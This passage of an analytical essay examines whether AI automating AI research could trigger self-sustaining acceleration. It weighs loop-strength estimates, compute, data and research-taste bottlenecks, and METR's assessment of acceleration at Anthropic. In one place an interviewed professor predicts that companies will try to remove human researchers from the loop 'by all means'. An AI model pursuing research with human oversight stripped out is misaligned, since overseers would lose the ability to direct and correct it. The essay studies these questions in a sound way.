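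Tadepalli gives half the weight in his own estimate to the cost of running a model, since this determines how many AI researchers can run on a given set of chips. For models that anyone can download, better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions by a factor of about 3.2 a year. This is the right thing to measure, but the data cover few models and only about a year and a half. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

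### Why one ECI point has to be worth 15%

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop's current strength. They rewrite their condition for self-sustaining acceleration so that the product of three numbers must be greater than one.

One of the numbers is the return to research, which they set at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. Another is how much capability a gain in efficiency produces. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, models trained with ten times as much computing power score about 15 points more. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency does the same, so each point takes about 15% more efficiency. (Allowing for compounding, it is closer to 17%.)

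The remaining number is how much one extra ECI point raises research productivity. With a return of 1, it takes about 15% more research effort to get 15% more efficiency, so each point has to make research at least 15% more productive, or the next point will take longer than the last. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach this threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

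There is almost no direct evidence on this, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A little over a year later, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. For an average of 15% per point, the gain would have to be more than ninefold.

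If the fourfold gain was real, the loop was therefore a little over half as strong as it needed to be. Cunningham and colleagues think that gain was very likely an overestimate. The survey also accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the 16 points don't correspond exactly.

### How much do the inputs matter?

Other plausible inputs change the result greatly. Each row in this table changes only one of the original inputs. A loop strength of 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

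| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| AI makes researchers twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to people's share of research, taken as a third | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |

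If efficiency really grows tenfold a year, the same survey puts the loop above the threshold rather than below it. But AI may have caused some of that growth. If so, research effort, which includes AI's work, must also have grown more than threefold a year, and the return is lower than the table assumes.

The last row matters because the survey asked about people's own productivity, while research also needs computing power for experiments. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people's work has the same one-third weight in determining research output, making them four times as productive raises output only about 1.6-fold. This calculation assumes that people's work can partly replace experiments, which may be too optimistic. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far such replacement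 is possible.

On the other hand, 9% is an average, and the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. If the first eight of the 16 points had made researchers only 17% more productive in total, the other eight would account for almost all of the fourfold gain and would already be worth about 15% each. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

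They also suggest a way to estimate the gain without relying on self-reported productivity. Older data on the trade-off between better models and more computing power imply that one ECI point is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more AI labour. The effect on research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If that share is a tenth, one point raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%. For a 15% gain, the share would have to be at least half.

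Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. It seems to be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share could still be small if it started very small, but its growth is better evidence than the staff survey that the loop is getting stronger. The method assumes that companies divide their money sensibly between people, experiments and AI, and that a trade-off measured on models from 2023 or earlier still holds.

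In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They consider arguments that an acceleration would soon fizzle out but find none overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one. The calibration also leaves out the slower economic loop. Including it would lower the threshold for progress as a whole.

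### A loop five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In a guest post on Noah Smith's blog in September 2026, he calculated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to start improving itself autonomously eventually, but doubts this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

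Naam's figure corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With Cunningham and colleagues' other numbers, that implies a gain of about 1.5% to 3% per ECI point, which would make research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points. This is plausible, since technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and the calculation that counts people as a third of research gives about 1.6. Trusting the Anthropic survey less, or applying it only to the work that people do, is therefore enough to get from Cunningham and colleagues' result to Naam's.

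Naam emphasises how little AI can do alone. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and by July they were doing no better than over the year so far. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour tasks at the same 80% success rate. The tasks are different, but Naam thinks the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

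This is good evidence against fully autonomous research in the near future, but weaker evidence about the loop today, because an AI that needs occasional help can still save a researcher a lot of time. The flat result is also hard to interpret if researchers gave better models harder problems at each task length.

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents makes AI faster but improves its ability to solve hard problems much less. This challenges the assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers roughly doubles the amount of research. If Naam is right, estimates of research returns based on human researchers overstate what AI researchers would achieve, even after full automation.

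A METR experiment supports the same conclusion. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers already compete to train as quickly as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests that extra copies of the same model soon stop finding improvements, and that the feedback loop depends much more on better models. But the agents' results came from a single run on one task, and a better model might have kept making progress for longer.

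In his introduction to Naam's first post, Smith calls the argument cogent but says it depends on many assumptions, and he remains agnostic. Patel's argument from mathematics is a more direct reply. In a passage quoted on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, Patel predicts that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist now. That would make research far more productive, whatever today's models add. Naam's calculation is a better guide to the present feedback loop than to one with much better AI researchers. Naam says that he may be wrong and that the numbers need updating as new data arrive.

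### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and, according to Noahpinion, concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last.

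This doesn't necessarily conflict with Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether better AI makes up for the growing difficulty. We can't answer that from rising research effort alone, especially if we measure progress in ECI points. With a return of 1, each point takes about 15% more research effort than the one before, and with a return of 2, it still takes about 7% more. The effort per point therefore rises even when the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Better AI more than makes up for the difficulty if each point raises research productivity by a larger percentage than the required effort.

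Garicano and Imas's evidence is more useful against the simpler view that AI progress must keep accelerating because it has accelerated recently. If companies have been paying more for each improvement, some of the acceleration came from increased spending. The acceleration could end when investors stop providing the money, even if the models are still improving.

The three results answer different questions. Garicano and Imas show that an obstacle exists, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much help from AI it would take to overcome it, and Naam judges that current AI provides a small fraction of that help. Naam's figure seems closer than 9% per point to the loop's actual strength when they wrote, because the 9% relies on a self-reported gain that even the people using it think is too high. But we can learn little from either estimate about how quickly the loop is strengthening, and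 if efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, both could be too low.

### What would METR's findings change?

Cunningham and colleagues, Naam and Tadepalli all published their calculations before METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration that had roughly doubled the company's pace. If METR is right, the most direct effect on these calculations would be a larger gain in research productivity per ECI point than cautious readings of the staff surveys suggest, and Naam's loop would be stronger too.

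Efficiency growth would also rise, perhaps by an implausible amount. Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Doubling the rate of improvement on a scale like the ECI would require effective compute to grow about 180-fold a year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so efficiency would have to grow about 40-fold a year, four times the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's internal score mostly reflects well-specified tasks, where training aimed at particular skills works unusually well. If so, the score may overstate how much its models have improved at open-ended research.

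Faster efficiency growth would raise the return to research only if research effort grew more slowly. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports that critics such as David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind objected to the findings. They pointed out that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public version of the report, or that its spending on computing power seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If much of that money went into experiments and running AI models as researchers, the return could stay the same or fall while progress sped up. Recalculating the return would require Anthropic's spending on staff, experiments and running its own models for research, both before and after the acceleration.

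## Could compute, data or human judgement hold progress back?

Most estimates of the feedback loop treat research effort as a single quantity, so more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. But AI research needs thinking, chips to run experiments on, data to train on, and good decisions about what to try. Automation would make thinking extremely plentiful, and the other inputs could then limit progress. In its report on Anthropic, METR found no significant bottleneck within 12 months, but a takeoff could last longer than that and would strain these inputs far more than today's research does.

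### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and training takes chips. Suppose AI gives a laboratory a thousand times as much research labour but no more chips. The effect on progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour *L* and compute *K* both start at 1 and have equal weight, the standard formula is

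research output = (½ × *K*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. (When σ is exactly 1, output is the square root of *K* × *L*.) If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. With *K* at 1 and *L* at 1,000, the sum in brackets is 0.5005, and output is one divided by that, or just under 2. Output is 1 when *K* and *L* are both 1, so a thousand times as much labour only about doubles it.

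| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 266 times | No limit |

If the elasticity is below one, adding AI researchers can raise output only up to a limit. Critics at Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. At that value, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now.

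The result also depends on the weights given to compute and labour. If compute counts for two thirds of research output instead of half, a thousandfold rise in labour at an elasticity of one multiplies output by 10 instead of 32. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a calculation with a compute weight of roughly two thirds cuts the return to research to about a third of its former value, below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

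### What do the laboratories' own choices show?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses data from AI companies because factories are a poor guide to AI research. Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips should respond by buying many more chips per researcher. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, for example, a 1% fall in the relative price of compute leads to about 2% more compute per researcher.

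On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. But they also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their research money on compute, which suggests that extra researchers couldn't replace the experiments. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

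With equal weights, the first version would turn a thousandfold rise in labour into a 330-fold rise in output, while the second would leave output unchanged. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is below one, an explosion, in which growth accelerates without limit, is possible only if ideas become easier to find as research advances. Human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

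The data can't show which version is right. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Any constant ratio would give the same results, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both of them, especially the second. The 2024 figure is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of that year's research and development compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently.

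The first result is also less robust than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, their estimate of the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of one. However, an elasticity of 0.89 with equal weights would still let research run about 300 times as fast as today. What matters most is how far the elasticity is below one, and that can't be determined from 27 observations with many guessed inputs.

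### Getting more out of the same chips

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that laboratories need chips in order to run experiments, and that abundant AI labour could help them get more experiments from the same hardware. AI systems could test ideas on smaller models, design each test more carefully, stop a run as soon as it was clearly failing, and make the code faster. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, has already found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

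Better algorithms help in the same way. If they halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on such models. One objection is that researchers want to experiment on models near the frontier, which also advances as algorithms improve. The largest training runs use all the computing power available, so a given set of chips allows no more frontier-sized experiments than before.

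Davidson replies that large experiments have already become scarcer, because the largest training runs have grown much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI chips. Yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument that compute will hold progress back. But companies also hired many more researchers in that time, and progress might have been faster with more large experiments.

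He distrusts the estimates from manufacturing for several reasons. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while a takeoff could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. And substitution is usually easier in the long run, after businesses have reorganised around the input they have most of. AI systems that think quickly might reorganise in days or weeks, although they would still have to wait for experiments to show whether the new arrangement worked.

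Davidson guesses that the elasticity lies between about 0.83 and 1. He reached this range partly by asking how fast AI software could improve if a laboratory had unlimited brilliant researchers. He thinks a limit below ten times today's speed is implausible, and he doubts it is below 30 times. He bases these judgements on thinking through what the researchers could do and talking to people in the field, so a sceptic could accept a lower limit.

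If he is right, limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of a surge but could stop it later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI achieves at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year without more hardware. At recent rates, with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, an increase that large would take more than four years. A much smaller surge would still count as sudden, and limited compute would be less likely to prevent it.

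A laboratory could also move chips from serving customers to research. Ten of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) mentioned this trade-off as a reason for companies to keep their best AI systems for research to themselves. A company that used half its chips to serve customers could double its research compute overnight. But it could do this only once, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the next data centre.

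### Improvements that only work at large scale

The plan to learn from smaller experiments has a serious weakness, because some of the most important improvements barely show up in small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, the older kind of neural network that transformers replaced. They trained both at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards.

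The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. By extending this trend, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of the leading models of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of those of 2023. The advantage grew because developers had more computing power, not because the transformer had changed.

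Another improvement with this property concerned how to use a larger computing budget. Developers following an influential 2020 study would have spent most of the extra power on bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind showed that they should increase model size and training data equally. This correction makes almost no difference to small models, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it makes large ones 3.7 times as efficient to train. Together, the two improvements account for 88% of the gain in efficiency they could explain between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. (The current version of their paper puts that gain at 3,360-fold, rather than the 6,930-fold of the earlier one.)

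Given these results, some of the measured algorithmic progress that researchers credit to new ideas may come from more computing power, which a laboratory full of AI researchers couldn't supply. Suppose nobody had discovered anything after the transformer, and companies had only trained larger transformers every year. Their methods would appear to become more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but would show no improvement over the first transformers.

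An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), judged this kind of scale dependence negligible because allowing for it barely improved the statistical fit. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues seem better evidence. Newer models over the past decade have nearly always been bigger too, so it is hard to separate the effect of date from the effect of size without retraining the older designs. But the results have to be extrapolated a long way from such small models, and the exact multiples depend on a trend line that could easily be slightly wrong. LSTMs have also had much less tuning at large scale than transformers, and the experiments don't cover better data or the reasoning models that came after 2023.

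If the growth of computing power slows, the results suggest that algorithmic progress will slow too. The benefit of existing scale-dependent methods would stop increasing, and researchers would find it harder to recognise new ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme model in which better algorithms help only until they match the available training compute. Beyond that point, further improvements add nothing until somebody builds more data centres. That construction isn't guaranteed, since local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

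But companies that could no longer expect more chips would look for methods that suit smaller models, as university researchers already do to some extent. The leading laboratories now have enormous computing power, so even if their supply stopped growing, they could still gain a lot from the next discovery as good as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues find that such discoveries are rare and account for most of the progress, so progress on fixed compute might come in jumps with long gaps between them.

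### Can AI make its own training data?

In some subjects, AI can produce its own training data. Suppose a model succeeds in only one in a hundred attempts at hard mathematics problems. If it makes a million attempts and a computer can reliably identify the correct answers, the developer gets 10,000 good solutions to train the next model on. Code works similarly, because developers can test a program by running it. Developers also build virtual environments where a model can practise a task many times and receive a score for each attempt.

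Training a new model on an older model's best answers doesn't work for a task with no quick and reliable way to check them. A model could write a million plans for running a company over the next 20 years, but nobody could sort the good ones from the bad ones in time to use them. If the developer trained the next model on all of them, it would learn the old model's mistakes too.

Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, thinks this will slow down automated AI research too. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, he argues that AI research involves many skills that people learn only through experience, such as designing experiments and coordinating dozens of projects, and that much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated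 their work, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt would fail, and such delays could add up to several years.

Companies that build training environments face a similar problem. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes them for several leading AI developers. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs experts in attacking AI systems, and the number it can hire is limited. He warns that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

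Davidson expects AI to overcome the shortage of data by learning more efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice. Davidson infers that a much better way of learning must exist, and that an AI that had it would need only a little human data in each new field. Reed answers that discovering new ways of learning is probably what an automated researcher would be worst at, and that efficient learning doesn't help if the data don't exist.

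Money may solve part of the problem. Transformer reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and that by some estimates they use around 20% of their computing power to generate data. That spending would make sense if data had been a major source of progress, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with Qwen3, a later model trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 can probably recall more from old, obscure forum posts, but users have little need for that.

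Patel and Han's comparison of datasets and network designs supports Millidge's view for basic training. Their starting dataset, from 2019, contained about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, developers could draw on the whole internet and use a separate model to predict which pages would be most useful. Gundlach and colleagues cite more modest evidence from a study of web datasets. Most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset.

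Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web pages gives a one-time boost, since developers eventually run out of bad pages to remove. Data for later training is more promising, because AI could help design the practice environments. Laboratories also employ the experts whose work they want to automate, and much of that work is code. They lack this advantage in most other professions, so the data bottleneck seems more likely to limit how widely AI's abilities spread than to prevent AI research from speeding up.

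### Does AI have research taste?

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. It matters more when chips are scarce. Suppose two researchers each have enough chips to run 100 experiments. One researcher's ideas work one time in 20, and the other's work one time in five. The first gets five successes, and the second gets 20 with the same number of chips.

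In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The survey is tiny, and the question covers general skill as well as research taste. But if the guess is roughly right, an AI with excellent taste would greatly relieve the compute bottleneck. If its taste were poor, it would waste chips or people would have to make all the choices themselves.

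The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This is substantial progress in a year, though Anthropic was testing its own product. The comparison also involved choosing the next step in an existing project, which is easier than deciding which projects to start.

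Evidence on complete projects is less encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which expert judges rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, but such ideas often turn out worse when implemented. They also cite an account of four attempts at fully autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Models can beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem, yet they often fail at complex debugging, so poor taste is only part of what holds AI back.

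AI could learn some kinds of research taste by practising. A small experiment may show within days which of two mixes of training data is better, so a laboratory could train a model on thousands of such choices. But it may take years to find out whether pursuing a new kind of network was the right decision, and there are very few such decisions to learn from. AI may therefore develop good taste in small improvements well before it can choose a new direction for the field.

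People could still be a bottleneck until then. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed commonly expected AI to start as a tool that speeds up research but depends on human oversight, then take over parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally run the whole research cycle. One professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck at that last stage and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the sample may favour people who already found the subject important.

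### A surge confined to checkable tasks

Progress can speed up even if some of these bottlenecks remain. In the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI keeps improving at AI research but not at most other jobs, which also involve skills with little training data.

Algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in most jobs grows more and more slowly. Suppose the total elasticity of algorithmic progress is 1.2, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 15%. But suppose each doubling also makes broader abilities, such as managing a company, 19% less responsive to further gains in efficiency. The second effect is larger, so the growth rate of those abilities falls by about 7% with every doubling.

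Progress could be very uneven. AI might solve famous mathematics problems and find new materials through computational chemistry, but improve slowly at work where results are hard to judge. A company's internal measures could then show explosive progress that few people outside it would notice in their own jobs. If the AI then found a more general way of learning and progress sped up in other kinds of work too, most people would have had little warning.

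### Growth spurts

A growth spurt stalls when the part of training that AI can't improve comes to dominate the cost. Suppose training has two necessary parts, with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂. Cunningham and colleagues add up their computing costs, so that overall efficiency *A* follows the formula

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If both parts start at 1, *A* is 0.5. If AI then makes the second part a hundred times as efficient but can't improve the first, 1/*A* falls from 2 to 1.01 and *A* rises to 0.99, so the efficiency of the whole less than doubles. This is the partial-automation formula again, applied to compute instead of working time.

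Growth would fade quickly. If AI doubled *A*₂ every month, overall efficiency would rise by 33% in the first month, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and 6% in the fourth. Someone who saw only the first month's figures might think an explosion had begun. But if the second part used 90% of the computing power at the start, overall efficiency could rise almost tenfold before it stalled.

AI will probably first improve the parts of AI development that take the least time and compute to test. An AI can rewrite the code that runs a finished model and measure within minutes whether the new code is faster. To test a new network design properly, it may have to train a large model, and small tests can be misleading for the reasons Gundlach and colleagues give. So a spurt of progress might begin with faster code and stall on network design.

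A stalled spurt can still make the next one larger. If the first part then became ten times as efficient, *A* would rise from 0.99 to about 9.1, a ninefold gain. Without the earlier hundredfold improvement in the second part, the same change would have raised overall efficiency by only 82%.

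## How much is AI speeding up research inside the laboratories?

A company can tell whether a spurt is stalling long before anyone else can, because it knows what each part of training costs and how well its unreleased models perform. Outsiders usually see only what the company chooses to publish. In 2026, however, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

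The researchers wanted to know whether progress at Anthropic had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was about to stop it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their summary of what Anthropic showed them, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used for different kinds of training, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed key staff about 15 times on a wide range of subjects, excluding particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

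In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

### About twice the earlier rate

The main published figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

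METR's overall judgement draws on the other evidence too. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment think that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval, as it should be, because the interval can't account for the chance that the index measures the wrong thing.

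The team hadn't expected this. Improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing computing power, so a clear acceleration would normally require some other input to grow very fast. It's mildly reassuring that the evidence changed the minds of people who started out doubtful, though the team still disagreed somewhat.

Much of the new evidence comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic has used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. In the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

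### One jump or a steeper line?

To detect an acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' AECI scores against time and chooses an earlier model as a breakpoint. It fits one straight line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one to measure the acceleration. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, adds that the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so nobody can compare an AECI score directly with a score on Epoch's index.

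The scores first rose well above the old trend with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic calculated that its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. This put it roughly five months ahead of the trend.

The size of the acceleration this implies depends greatly on the breakpoint. Suppose, for illustration, that all the earlier models fell exactly on the old line and that the new line runs straight from the breakpoint to Mythos Preview.

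| Breakpoint | Points gained since then | Yearly rate | Compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months earlier | 8.1 | 48 | 3.6 times |
| 6 months earlier | 12.6 | 25 | 1.9 times |
| 12 months earlier | 19.4 | 19 | 1.4 times |

The jump is the same size in every row. A late breakpoint makes the acceleration look huge because it attributes the extra points to only a few weeks. With only one model so far above the trend, Anthropic could have got almost any estimate from modest to spectacular, depending on where it put the breakpoint. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only about one point above the old line. But it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it couldn't show whether the company's best models were still improving at the new rate.

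The public models were therefore consistent with either one unusually good result, after which Anthropic returned to its old pace, or a lasting increase in its pace. Mowshowitz thought the first explanation was defensible based on the public models alone, but that the unreleased models ruled it out.

METR's confidence interval is weaker evidence against a one-time jump. If Anthropic had gained 5.8 extra points once and otherwise kept to its old pace, its progress over a year would have been about 1.4 times the old amount, just below METR's lower limit of 1.5. A line fitted through scores with a jump in the middle can also be somewhat steeper than that 1.4 figure implies. Several later models also scored well above the old trend, which is better evidence, but there are few of them, and only Anthropic and METR have seen how they perform.

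### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

Faster progress could come from more computing power, more staff or better human ideas, as well as from AI. METR is confident that it didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's training compute has grown enormously, but steady growth adds about the same number of index points every year, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth rate had risen.

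Doubling the pace through compute alone would require training compute to grow about 60-fold each year, instead of the usual 4.5-fold. METR had figures for training compute in many areas and would probably have noticed a change that large. But these figures don't rule out an increase in the chips that Anthropic used for experiments, or in the number of people doing research.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, Infobae reports, but it is very uncertain about that figure. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

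On that guess, the extra help from AI has less than doubled the speed of research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace would have reached 1.2 without the extra help, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation gives 1.2 with METR's low figure of 1.3 for the overall acceleration, and 2.1 with its high figure of 3. These results slightly understate AI's total effect, since researchers already had some help from it before October 2025.

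The figures also lag, because a new model's score reflects research that people did with older models and can't show how useful the new one will be. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it therefore asked separately whether AI had dramatically accelerated research while Anthropic was developing the model and whether using the finished model would do so now. Even if METR's estimate for October is right, the models that Anthropic finished training that autumn could already be speeding up research by more than that.

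### Assistants or autonomous researchers?

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. This fits what Anthropic wrote in June, that Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as skilled people. The company also said that in engineering, people can give Claude a goal and let it find a method. It added that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing the goals.

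Another of Anthropic's measures seems to show much more autonomy. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The category covers work that Claude does under human supervision, so "leads" does not mean that Claude is in charge. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, and errors in their ratings of how much people contributed would distort the result.

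This index is compatible with METR's account. Imagine research that used to take people 100 days, and suppose that the work Claude leads now takes no time at all. The other 74 days remain, so the research goes only 1.35 times as fast. To reach the 1.7 that METR's guess implies, people would also have to get through the remaining work about 1.26 times as fast. If supervising Claude takes time, they would need to gain even more from its help with everything else. (This leaves out waiting for experiments, and it assumes that Anthropic's 26% is a share of working time.)

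OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September, announcing that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and said it was making strong progress, according to The Indian Express.

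AI looks less impressive in OpenAI's chart of research tasks done without help, which shows no sign of improvement on 15-minute tasks by July. Naam uses the chart to argue that AI can do little alone. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

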